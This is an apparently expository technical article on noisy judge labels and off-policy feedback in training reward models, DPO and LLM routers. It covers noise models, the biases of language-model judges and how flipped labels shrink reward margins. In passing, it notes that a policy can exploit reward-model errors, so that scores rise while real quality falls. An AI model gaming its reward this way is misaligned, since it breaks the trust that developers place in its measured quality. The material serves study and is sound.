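# Noisy Judge Labels and Off-Policy Feedback in Training Reward Models and Routers

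## Reward models, routers and the feedback they learn from

A reward model gives each answer a score that serves as a proxy for its quality. To train a language model, developers score its answers with the reward model and adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A router chooses which of several language models will respond to each query before any answer is written, weighing the likely quality of the response against its cost.

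Reward models and routers both learn from labels that a judge gives to answers. The judge may be a human annotator, a user, another language model or an automatic checker. Judges make mistakes, and the answers they labelled often came from a different model than the one developers are now training or serving. The effect of either problem depends on how a label becomes a score and how that score shapes a model's behaviour.

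### From pairs of answers to a score

Most reward models learn from comparisons, which are often easier to collect than expert-written answers, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, point out. A language model writes two answers to a prompt x, and a judge picks the better one. Turning such picks into scores takes an assumption about how preference depends on quality. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one answer to another is a logistic function of the difference between their rewards:

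P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two answers with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and an answer whose reward is higher by 2 has an 88% chance. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, derive the formula by assuming that the judge perceives each answer's reward plus a random error. If the errors are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, the formula holds exactly. Under this model, a judge will sometimes pick the answer with the lower reward, and will do so more often when the two rewards are close.

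Training then adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. With y⁺ for the preferred answer and y⁻ for the other, the cross-entropy loss on one pair is

loss = −ln σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

Suppose the reward model scores answer A at 1.2 and answer B at 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is 0.69, so the model's estimated probability that a judge prefers A is 69%. If the label names A, the loss is −ln 0.69, or 0.37, and training widens the gap between the scores, with a gradient of size 0.31 with respect to that gap. If the label names B, the loss is −ln 0.31, or 1.17, and training narrows the gap, with a gradient of size 0.69. The gradient is more than twice as large for the unexpected label, which helps if the judge is right and the reward model is wrong, but does harm if the judge is wrong and the reward model is right.

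The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 10 to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves it unchanged, and developers have to fix the zero point by convention. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) set it so that answers written by their annotators scored 0 on average. To save labour, they also asked annotators to rank four to nine answers at a time, since a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. Pairs from one ranking are so alike that the reward model overfitted in a single pass when they shuffled the pairs into one dataset, so they had to process all the pairs from a prompt together.

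Giving each answer a single score also forces preferences into a consistent order, but a group's preferences may not have one. Zeng and colleagues give the case of three people who rank three answers 3-1-2, 2-3-1 and 1-2-3. Each person is consistent, but a majority prefers answer 1 to 2, 2 to 3, and 3 to 1. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, even if every label reflects the person's true preference.

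### The score in reinforcement learning, and the KL penalty

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action. For a language model, the action is a whole answer, and π(y | x) is the probability that the model writes answer y to prompt x. Reinforcement learning samples answers from the current policy, scores them with the reward model, and shifts probability towards the answers that scored well.

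If the score were the only aim, the policy could exploit the reward model's errors, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for drifting from the starting model π₀:

maximise the average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is the average, over answers that the new policy writes, of ln(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)). It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they diverge. If the starting model writes an answer once in a thousand tries and the new policy writes it twenty times in a thousand, the ratio is 20 and its logarithm is about 3. With β at 0.1, the penalty is then 0.3, and the answer needs at least that much extra reward to offset it. In practice, developers apply the penalty at each token (a word or piece of a word) and add the reward at the end.

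The penalty dates from the method's first use on language models, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), which also includes a variant that collects new samples during training and periodically retrains the reward model on them. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes the penalty as a way to keep the policy near the answers the reward model was trained on, which limits overoptimization, where the score keeps rising while real quality stalls or falls.

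The penalised objective has an exact solution, at least on paper:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x), a sum over all possible answers, makes the probabilities add up to 1. For the pair above, whose scores differ by 0.8, the best policy multiplies the starting odds of A against B by e^(0.8/β). That factor is 2.2 at β = 1 and nearly 3,000 at β = 0.1. A scoring error of 0.8 changes the odds by the same factor.

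### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, removes the separate reward model. They solved the equation above for the reward, which gives r(x, y) = β ln(π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + β ln Z(x). Nobody can compute Z(x), since it runs over all possible answers. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and there Z(x) cancels. Substituting into the earlier loss leaves

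loss = −ln σ( β ln[π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)] − β ln[π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)] )

The language model's own probabilities now determine the reward. If training has doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved that of the other, then with β at 0.1 the implied difference in reward is 0.1 × ln 4, or 0.14, and the loss is 0.63. As with the reward model, a pair counts for more when the policy currently orders it against the label. Because there is no reward model in between, a wrong label affects the policy directly.

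DPO needs no sampling during training and can use answers from any model, which *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) counts as an advantage. But it can also shift probability to answers no judge has seen. In a small example that Zeng and colleagues reproduce, the starting model splits its probability between two answers and never writes a third, and the data hold one comparison, won by the first. Any policy that drops the second answer and keeps some probability on the first minimises the DPO loss, even if it moves nearly all its probability to the third. Reinforcement learning with the KL penalty cannot produce that policy, because the starting model gives the third answer no probability. Rafailov and colleagues' own recipe for DPO draws the pairs from the starting model. For public datasets whose source model is unavailable, they first train a substitute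 on the preferred answers to bring it closer to the source model.

### The router's decision rule

A reward model scores an existing answer. *RouteLLM* (Ong, Almahairi and colleagues, 2024) stresses that a router has to choose a model before any answer is written. The router can therefore only estimate how good each model's answer is likely to be. The financial incentive for routing is large, and the paper cites two models from the same company whose prices differed by a factor of more than fifty.

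*Meta-Router* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) gives the simplest form of the rule for routing between two models. Let m(q) be the expected quality gain from sending query q to the expensive model instead of the cheap one, and let w be the gain that justifies the extra cost. The router should choose the expensive model if and only if m(q) > w. If answers are scored only as right or wrong, the gain is 1 when only the expensive model is right, −1 when only the cheap one is, and 0 otherwise. For example, if the expensive model alone is right on 30% of queries of some kind and the cheap one alone on 10%, then m(q) is 0.2, and the router should choose the expensive model if w is 0.15 but not if w is 0.25. An error in estimating m(q) changes the choice only if it puts the estimate on the other side of w from the true value.

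Other routers use variants of this rule. Ong and colleagues estimate the probability that the strong model wins the comparison and call that model when the probability reaches a threshold α. This is convenient with preference data, but a likely win may be narrow, and the threshold accounts for price only implicitly. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) notes that operators must reset such a threshold whenever the price gap changes, even if both models' answers stay the same. With many models, routers commonly pick the one with the highest predicted quality minus λ times predicted cost. For two models, this reduces to Zhang and colleagues' rule, with w equal to λ times the difference in cost.

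A router that follows the rule perfectly leaves the hardest queries to the cheap model. In *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*, Wang, White and colleagues (2026) model the chance of a correct answer as σ(ability − difficulty). For models of ability 2 and 0, using the stronger one raises that chance by 0.46 on a query of difficulty 1 but by only 0.04 on one of difficulty 5, where both will probably fail. Wang and colleagues also tested six commercial routers in 14 settings, and none beat a random choice between two well-chosen models at equal cost. They blame this routing objective and poorly chosen sets of models, so cleaner feedback alone would probably not close the gap.

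### Where the labels and the answers come from

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired, screened and trained about 40 contractors to label comparisons, but two of them agreed on only 72.6% of comparisons. Labels from users cost less. Ong and colleagues used 80,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. In ordinary products people rarely see two answers side by side, and in *CleanRM*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead use reactions to a single answer, such as clicks and likes. User behaviour can also train a router. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the router that launched with GPT-5 learned from users switching models, preference rates and measured correctness.

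Language-model judges make labels cheaper still. Ong and colleagues used GPT-4 to help produce about 120,000 comparisons for around $700. Automatic checkers, which compare an answer with a key or run code against tests, can replace the reward model altogether. Zeng and colleagues describe one such scheme for reasoning models that gives 2 points for a fully correct answer, −1.5 for a mismatch and −2 for an answer the checker cannot parse.

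The logging policy is the one that produced the training data, and the target policy is the one that developers are training, scoring or deploying. Data are on-policy when the two are the same and off-policy when they differ. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) also counts data from a recent checkpoint of the model in training as on-policy. Most comparisons for InstructGPT came from models that had not yet been through reinforcement learning, with some from models that had. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), DPO datasets often come from an older checkpoint or another model family. The alternative it describes is online DPO, in which developers sample several answers from the current policy, use a reward model to pick the best and the worst, train on that pair, and repeat.

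A router's action is its choice of model, so the logging policy is whatever chose the models when the data was logged. To train a router, developers can run every candidate model on a set of queries and label all the answers. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) observe in *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback* that most routers learn this way, although a deployed router gets bandit feedback, which shows the outcome of only the model it chose. *OrcaRouter* (2026) starts with complete labels and can then update on bandit feedback from live traffic.

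### Two separate faults

Label noise is any difference between the recorded label and the label that training is meant to capture. Off-policy data come from a logging policy that differs from the target policy, so the mismatch is in which answers or choices were judged.

Suppose an old model and a new one are asked at what temperature water boils 3,000 metres above sea level. The correct answer is about 90 °C. The old model often wrote 100 °C, and an annotator correctly marked that answer as bad. The new model never writes 100 °C, so this label gives no direct help in telling its good answers from its poor ones. The new model nearly always writes 90 °C, but a judge who remembers the sea-level figure marks it wrong. This second label is false, and it applies to the kind of answer on which the reward model needs to be accurate.

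Rechecking the labels would correct the second record but not the first. Collecting fresh answers from the new model would fix the first record's off-policy problem, but if the same judge labelled them, more would be labelled wrongly because more would say 90 °C.

Router logs can have the same two faults. If an old router sent every coding query to the cheap model, its log has no evidence about the expensive model on coding queries, even if every label is correct. A log can also cover a model that the new router calls often but contain a wrong label, for example because a user approved a confident but mistaken answer.

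## What makes a judge's label wrong

A judge who marks 90 °C as the wrong boiling point for water at 3,000 metres has made a clear mistake. When people disagree about which of two answers is better, it may be unclear whether any label is wrong. Errors can be random or follow a pattern, and collecting more labels reduces the effect of only the random ones.

### Four kinds of label noise

Suppose a label is 1 for a good answer and 0 for a bad one. Let y* be the true label, which training should capture, and y the label the judge recorded. Under symmetric noise, every label flips with the same probability ε, regardless of the answer or its true label. An annotator who hits the wrong key on a random 5% of answers produces symmetric noise with ε = 0.05.

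Flip rates can also depend on the true label, and it then takes two numbers to describe the noise:

μ = P(y = 0 | y* = 1), the share of good answers that the judge marks bad

ν = P(y = 1 | y* = 0), the share of bad answers that the judge marks good

A lenient judge has a low μ and a high ν. In *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026), GPT-5.4 stood in for human annotators and accepted 43% of what people rejected (its false positive rate). If such a judge also rejected 10% of good answers, it would approve 133 answers from a set of 100 good and 100 bad ones, and 43 of those approved would be bad.

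In example-dependent noise, the flip rate varies with the answer as well as its true label, so μ and ν become functions μ(x) and ν(x). *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a survey, considers this the more realistic model but notes that most methods avoid it because it is complex. In *CleanRM*, Pan and colleagues illustrate it with two pairs of answers. In the first pair, the user asks for a meeting at 10 AM and one answer moves it to 2 PM, so annotators will rarely pick the wrong answer. In the second pair, one answer offers practical help and the other offers sympathy, and labels vary much more. Symmetric and label-dependent noise cannot represent this difference because, as *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) points out, both treat all examples with the same true label alike.

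If the correct label is the answer with the higher reward, the Bradley–Terry model implies example-dependent noise, because judges pick the wrong answer more often when the two rewards are close. Training a reward model requires these errors, because it estimates the gap between the rewards from how often they occur.

The fourth kind is systematic bias, in which errors follow a feature unrelated to quality, such as length, formatting or position. It is example-dependent noise with a predictable direction. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) define it as a systematic shift in verdicts when the irrelevant feature is changed and the quality of the answers is kept fixed. In one of their examples, a correct answer states that 0.9 is greater than 0.11, while a wrong answer cites an impressive-sounding book for the opposite claim. A judge with an authority bias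 prefers the wrong answer. Zhou and colleagues reserve "judgment error" for misjudging quality itself, for instance by accepting that the square root of 36 is 7.

The order in which a judge sees two answers can change the kind of noise in its labels. Suppose a judge errs on 5% of pairs when the better answer comes first and on 25% when it comes second. If the label records which position won, the flip rate depends on the true label. If developers shuffle the order, each pair has the same 15% chance of a wrong winner, so the noise is symmetric. If the better answer was already equally likely to be in either position, shuffling doesn't change the average number of errors, but it stops them from favouring one source of answers over another.

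### What repeated labelling can fix

If every judge errs independently on 20% of pairs, a majority of three is wrong on 10%, a majority of five on 6% and a majority of nine on 2%. The calculation assumes that each judge is more likely to be right than wrong on every pair. If a misleading pair gives each judge a 60% chance of error, a majority of nine is wrong 73% of the time, and extra votes make the wrong label look more certain.

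Extra votes don't correct a bias or a gap in knowledge that the judges share. A judge that favours long answers will favour them on every vote. An annotator who remembers only water's boiling point at sea level would mark 90 °C wrong every time, even when the question is about high altitude.

A standard formula from survey statistics estimates how much independent information n votes contain:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

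Here ρ is the average correlation between the judges' errors. When ρ = 0, the n votes are equivalent to n independent votes, but when ρ is positive, they are equivalent to at most 1/ρ independent votes, however many judges vote.

Asking the same language model for more verdicts barely improves the label. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, sampled several verdicts from each judge and found that the errors in those verdicts had correlations of 0.94–0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66–0.71 for MiniMax models. Going from one vote to five raised the smallest Qwen3 judge's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

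Panels of different models do only slightly better. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from another, taking the majority label from 100 human annotators as correct. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so their nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. Weighting the votes by estimated accuracy closed at most 11% of the gap between this panel and one whose judges erred independently.

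Better judges can share more of their mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. The three averaged 92% accuracy, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made their three votes equivalent to 1.4 independent ones. A panel of eleven frontier and small open models was equivalent to 3.8 independent votes, but its majority vote was less accurate than that of the three strong judges (91.5% against 93.3%).

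Both studies count any disagreement with the reference label as an error, so a mistake in the reference can make all the judges look wrong on the same item. Hossain and colleagues flipped up to 10% of their reference labels at random and saw little change in the correlation for their main panel of small models. This rules out random mistakes in the reference as the main cause of the correlation, but biased mistakes could still be the cause.

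### When annotators value different things

In the earlier pair, one answer offers practical help and the other sympathy. If 80 of 100 annotators choose the practical answer, it may be better and the other 20 may have chosen wrongly, or all 100 may have correctly reported what they prefer. If each pair in the dataset has only one anonymous label, the data would look the same in both cases.

Pan and colleagues take the first view. They posit a true preference behind every label, and in their example it favours the practical answer, so votes for sympathy are noise, even though they grant that neither quality always matters more. Training should then recover the true preference, for instance by using the majority label or by correcting for the flip rate. Their noise model relates the two distributions by

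P(y = 1) = (1 − μ − ν) · P(y* = 1) + ν

When 80% of labels are for the practical answer and both flip rates are 0.2, the equation gives P(y* = 1) = 1, so the correction turns an 80–20 split into unanimity. This is the right result if the minority made mistakes, but if they have different values, it deletes their preference from the data.

On the second view, labels mix several legitimate preferences. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects the label but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's values. They imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off and prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which are aid for low-income students. Suppose that leaving the grants out benefits 80% of users by 1 unit each and harms the other 20% by 10 units each.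 The average user is then 1.2 units worse off. But 80% of labels favour leaving the grants out, and a Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to the labels scores that answer ln 4, or about 1.39, higher. Doubling the harm to the poorer students would leave this gap unchanged, because each label records only which answer a user prefers.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a general version of this result. With unlimited data and pairs drawn uniformly at random, a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks answers by Borda count, the average probability that an answer beats the alternatives. The score reflects how many people prefer an answer but not how strongly. Annotators who want to influence the ranking also have a reason to misreport their preferences.

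If labels mix different preferences, training should preserve the disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues learn a distribution of scores for each answer, and *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) tests reward models that predict a mean and a spread on datasets with several annotations per comparison. Another option is to specify which preference should apply. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that mixing pairs with opposite preferences taught its reward models spurious cues such as text format, and that writing down the intended preference for each pair helped avoid this.

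The results in *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) make it hard to blame carelessness for most of the disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two datasets that kept each annotator's label. Annotators favoured different answers on 39% of all pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, even when pairs with only ties or slight preferences are not counted as disagreements. The researchers sorted a sample of these disagreements by cause, allowing several causes per pair. Differences over length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, and an ambiguous request in 20% and 22%. Mistakes in an answer, which some annotators may have missed or weighed less heavily, played a part in 14% and 24%. The sorting required judgment, and the researchers agreed with one another only moderately.

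A label can be in the minority without being noise. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) counts a label as an error if the annotator had an invalid reason for it, such as haste, a misread instruction or a fault in the interface. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses a test that is easier to apply. It filters out logically inconsistent labels but keeps differences of degree, as when one annotator grades a pair "good, normal" and another grades it "good, bad".

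Some annotators may have no preference at all, a case that neither test covers. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some annotators' responses reflect a stable preference, some reflect a weak one that the annotation task helped to create, and some reflect none. In the last case, there is no true label to compare the recorded label with.

In many of the remaining cases, whether a label is wrong depends on the purpose of the reward model. If a company has decided that its product should give short answers, a label that rewards length is noise, even if the annotator sincerely prefers longer answers. The same label is valid data if the aim is to represent what users want.

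### How often judges agree

Agreement between people was modest in the early preference datasets. For InstructGPT, people agreed 72.6% of the time. *Two Minds Better Than One* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) cites rates of 60–70% from Anthropic and NVIDIA. For MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions from 2023, *MindTailor* (2026) cites about 63%, or 81% when ties are excluded.

If two annotators each err independently at rate e, they agree with probability (1 − e)² + e², so agreement of 60–70% corresponds to an error rate of 18–28%, not 30–40%. This estimate assumes that a correct answer exists. The true error rate is lower if much of the disagreement is about values, and higher if annotators share mistakes.

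Current language-model judges agree with people almost as often as people agree with one another on tasks with clear criteria. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), three annotators graded the factual recall of four frontier models, and their labels matched a GPT-5.6-Sol judge's 90–93% of the time. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) used a fixed rubric to decide whether an answer showed a given kind of undesirable behaviour. Its judge agreed with people on 86.7% of labels, compared with 88.9% agreement among people.

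Agreement falls when the task calls for taste. *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) had people and language models compare research ideas, with ties allowed. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 gave the same verdict as a person 64–65% of the time, while two people agreed with each other only 44% of the time. Most mismatches involved a tie on one side, and the verdicts were opposite in at most 10% of comparisons. A judge with less random error than a person can match people more often than they match each other, because a comparison between two people includes both people's random error.

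A judge's agreement rate depends on the reference labels as well as the judge. In Hossain and colleagues' study, the three frontier models matched 92% of the labels in RewardBench but only 71% in PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. In Yang and colleagues' study, the best judge on LLMBar, where one answer in each pair is clearly better, reached 90%, but the best judge on Chatbot Arena votes, a different one, reached only 74%. Lower agreement could come from worse judging, errors in the reference labels or real differences in taste, and the percentage alone is not enough to tell which.

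### Why a flagged share is not an error rate

Automatic audits can estimate label noise with less effort. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) audited five public datasets with Cleanlab, an open-source tool that flags labels that conflict with a classifier's predictions.

| Dataset | Who labelled it | Samples | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
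| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 118,251 | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | A language model | 97,816 | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 38.97% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.77% |

Pan and colleagues describe the flagged samples as potentially noisy, and a flag means only that the classifier's prediction differs from the label. The label may be correct and the example unusual, or the label may reflect a minority preference. False alarms are likely in HH-RLHF, where, as Siththaranjan and colleagues note, annotators judged one part of the data for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. A classifier that isn't given the criterion for each example could flag labels that were correct under the annotators' instructions.

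This kind of audit can also miss errors, especially biased ones. If a judge consistently rewards length, the classifier can learn to do the same, so its predictions agree with the wrong labels. The error rate in PKU-SafeRLHF could therefore be much higher than 1.44%. Three strong judges disagreed with that dataset's labels 29% of the time on average, although that test used comparisons between answers and Pan and colleagues worked with scores for single answers. Measuring the real error rate would require trusted labels on a random sample that included unflagged examples.

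### Measured biases of language-model judges

The broadest recent catalogue is JudgeBiasBench, the benchmark that Zhou and colleagues built. It covers twelve biases in four groups:

- the surface of the answer: length, cited authorities, attractive formatting, confident tone, flattery, emotional tone and concrete detail
- the context: a claim that most people prefer one answer, or a phrase between the answers that suggests second thoughts
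- the presentation: which answer comes first
- identity: a mention of gender or race.

The researchers started from pairs that people had labelled and added a cue that should not matter, usually one that favoured the worse answer. They measured what share of each judge's originally correct verdicts became wrong. Across 18 judges, all from 2025 or earlier, the overall rate ranged from 10.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 42.4% for Prometheus-7B, a model trained specifically to judge. Accuracy was a poor predictor of robustness. Two reward models built on Llama 3.1 were both right on about 83% of the original pairs, but the cues made 11.4% of one model's correct verdicts wrong and 23.3% of the other's.

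This measure includes some instability as well as bias. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the cues turned 384 correct verdicts wrong and 291 wrong verdicts correct, which suggests that many verdicts were unstable. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the counts were 1,087 and 118, a much clearer sign of bias towards the cue.

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) used pairs in which neither answer deserved to win. It measured bias towards a feature as the share of verdicts in its favour minus the share against it. Formatting had the largest effect. On pairs with the same content, five judges favoured markdown (headings, lists and bold type) over plain prose by margins of 0.10 to 0.76. Readers might find markdown easier to use, so Soumik had two people compare 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while four of the five judges chose it 73–97% of the time. The human figure is rough because there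 were so few pairs, but the gap is large for most of the judges.

The effect of length varied by judge in the same study. Llama 3.3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred padded answers, GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter version. Applying the same length correction to every judge would therefore improve some judges' labels and make others worse.

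Position had almost no effect, with margins of at most 0.04, but the test used identical answers. A judge can call those a tie, and preferences for the first and second positions cancel out in the average. When Yang and colleagues reversed the order of different answers on LLMBar, whose pairs are designed to mislead, MiniMax-M2.7 changed 14.7% of its verdicts, so position can still matter when the choice is difficult.

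Bias can also come from the judge's prompt. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, gave a Llama 3.1 judge four worked examples and varied how many of them ended in acceptance. Each time, the judge decided whether the same answers to questions about videos matched a reference. The researchers compared its verdicts with a human consensus on 200 answers from each of two datasets.

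When one or two of the four examples ended in acceptance, the judge's acceptance rate stayed within 2.5 points of the human rate. When three did, the judge's rate rose to 29.5 points above the human rate on one dataset and 19.5 points above it on the other. Examples that leaned towards rejection caused no matching fall. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already leaned towards acceptance, so examples of acceptance reinforced that tendency, while examples of rejection only offset it.

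Their counts also show that a judge can get the acceptance rate nearly right while mislabeling many answers. On the first dataset, people accepted 113 answers and rejected 87. With three accepting examples, the judge accepted 66 of the 87 bad answers and rejected 7 of the 113 good ones, so ν was 0.76 and μ was 0.06. With one of the balanced sets, ν was 0.46 and μ was 0.37, and the acceptance rate was nearly right only because the two kinds of error cancelled out.

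The evidence for a one-way effect comes from only one small judge and one set of accepting examples, which also had a different mix of question types. A test with only one example in the prompt found an effect in the same direction, but nobody has shown the pattern for judges that compare two answers. Still, balancing the examples takes little effort, and developers who pick only good answers as examples will tend to create the harmful imbalance. Changing the prompt's wording can also help. For the GPT-5.4 judge that accepted 43% of what people rejected, adding one sentence asking for conservative judgments raised Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, from 0.40 to 0.48. Kappa between expert annotators was 0.72.

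## What noisy labels do to a reward model

A reward model learns its scores from how often each answer is labeled the winner, so wrong labels distort those scores. Randomly flipped labels shrink the differences between scores but mostly keep their order. Errors that follow a pattern can change the order, and collecting more labels of the same kind does not restore it.

### How random flips shrink the margins

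Let p be the true probability that answer A beats answer B, and suppose every label flips with probability ε. A recorded win for A is either a true win that the judge recorded correctly, with probability (1 − ε)p, or a true loss that flipped, with probability ε(1 − p). The observed win rate is the sum, which matches the earlier noise equation with μ and ν both set to ε:

p̃ = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p

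Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, use the same mixture of the true preference and its opposite to simulate noisy data. Subtracting ½ from both sides shows what happens to the better answer's lead:

p̃ − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½)

If labels are flipped with probability ε below ½, the better answer wins more than half the time, but its margin over ½ is multiplied by 1 − 2ε. At ε = 0.2, a true win rate of 0.9 becomes 0.74. At ε = 0.5, each answer wins half the time, and at higher values the worse answer wins more often.

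The Bradley–Terry model converts win rates into reward gaps through the logistic function, which makes the shrinkage uneven. At ε = 0.2 the gaps change as follows:

| True reward gap | True win rate | Observed win rate | Apparent reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 1.36 |

The smallest gap keeps about 60% of its size and the largest only 27%. No gap can appear larger than ln((1 − ε)/ε), which is 1.39 here. At a score gap of 1.39, the model gives the better answer a 0.8 chance of winning, so a correct label widens the gap with a gradient of size 0.2 and a wrong one narrows it with a gradient of size 0.8. Correct labels are four times as common as wrong ones, so the two effects cancel and the gap stops growing.

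The apparent gaps between rewards are also no longer additive. Take three answers with true rewards 2, 1 and 0. The neighbouring answers appear 0.57 apart, so the best and worst should appear 1.14 apart, but they appear only 0.99 apart. No set of scores reproduces all three gaps. If judges compare each pair equally often, the closest Bradley–Terry fit gives scores of about 0.52, 0 and −0.52.

Symmetric label flips don't change how a Bradley–Terry model fitted to uniformly drawn pairs ranks any number of answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that such a model ranks answers by their average win rate, and symmetric flips apply the same increasing function to every average.

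A developer could offset uniform shrinkage by lowering β, the weight of the KL penalty, because the best policy depends only on the reward divided by β. Uneven shrinkage is harder to undo. Suppose β would be 1 with clean labels, and the developer lowers it to 0.57 so that true gaps of 1 regain their full effect. A true gap of 5 then multiplies the odds in favour of the better answer by 11, compared with 148 under clean labels, so the policy would still write clearly bad answers too often.

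### The case that more data is enough

The formula supports a common argument that noise is mostly harmless if there is enough data. It needs three premises:

- Every label flips with the same probability, below one half, so the expected win rates keep their order.
- The data are unlimited, so the observed win rates settle at their expected values.
- The reward model fits those win rates and does not memorize individual labels.

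The number of labels needed to detect one response's lead over another grows with the inverse square of the lead. Flipping labels at rate ε shrinks the lead by a factor of 1 − 2ε, so it multiplies the number of labels needed by roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)². That is 2.8 times as many labels at ε = 0.2, about 6 times at 0.3 and 25 times at 0.4. Most datasets have one label per pair, so the reward model has to learn the win rates by pooling similar pairs.

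Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, prove a version of the argument for DPO and related losses. They treat the model's internal representations of prompts as points on a sphere in two clusters, one for each correct answer. After a limited number of training steps, the error rate on new prompts stays near zero for flip rates up to

ε ≤ ½ − O( ((2 + γ)/γ) · √(ln N / N) )

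Here N is the number of labels, γ measures how tightly the points cluster, and O(·) omits a constant. The limit approaches ½ as N grows. For loose clusters, N must grow at least in proportion to 1/(γ²(1 − 2ε)²), ignoring logarithmic factors.

Im and Li's experiments agree with the theory. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on sets of statements, with each set about one behaviour, and flipped up to half the labels. Accuracy stayed high at higher flip rates for "willingness to make acausal trades" than for "desire to remove safety precautions". The two classes were far apart in the model's representations for the first behaviour and close together for the second. Llama 3.2 3B separated the classes less well and was less robust to flipped labels. However, the theory only covers a choice between two one-token answers, which is far simpler than ranking long answers.

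The limit on training steps matters because it does the work of the third premise. A large enough model can reduce its training loss almost to zero by widening the gap on every pair in the recorded direction, including the pairs with wrong labels. In their optimal-transport paper, Pan and colleagues split the expected loss on an example x into two parts:

(1 − ρ(x)) · loss against the true label + ρ(x) · loss against a wrong label

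where ρ(x) is the chance that the label is wrong. Ordinary training minimises the sum, so it rewards the model for fitting the errors too. With many labels on similar examples, the correct ones outweigh the wrong ones wherever ρ(x) is below one half. With a single label and many passes over the data, nothing outweighs a wrong label.

Wrong labels seem to take longer to learn. In *Two Minds Better Than One*, Zhang and colleagues tracked the loss on each HH-RLHF pair over several passes. Most pairs had a low and steady loss, but some had a persistently high loss, and others had a fluctuating loss and nearly random predictions. In many of the fluctuating pairs, people found the two responses hard to tell apart. A high loss, like a Cleanlab flag, suggests that a label may be wrong but doesn't prove it.

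### When errors depend on the answer

Example-dependent noise violates the first premise, even if every flip rate is below 50%. In the earlier example with rewards 2, 1 and 0, the best answer might be technical and hard to assess, so that labels flip 40% of the time on both pairs that include it and never on the remaining pair. The best answer would then beat the second 55% of the time and the third 58% of the time, while the second would beat the third 73% of the time.

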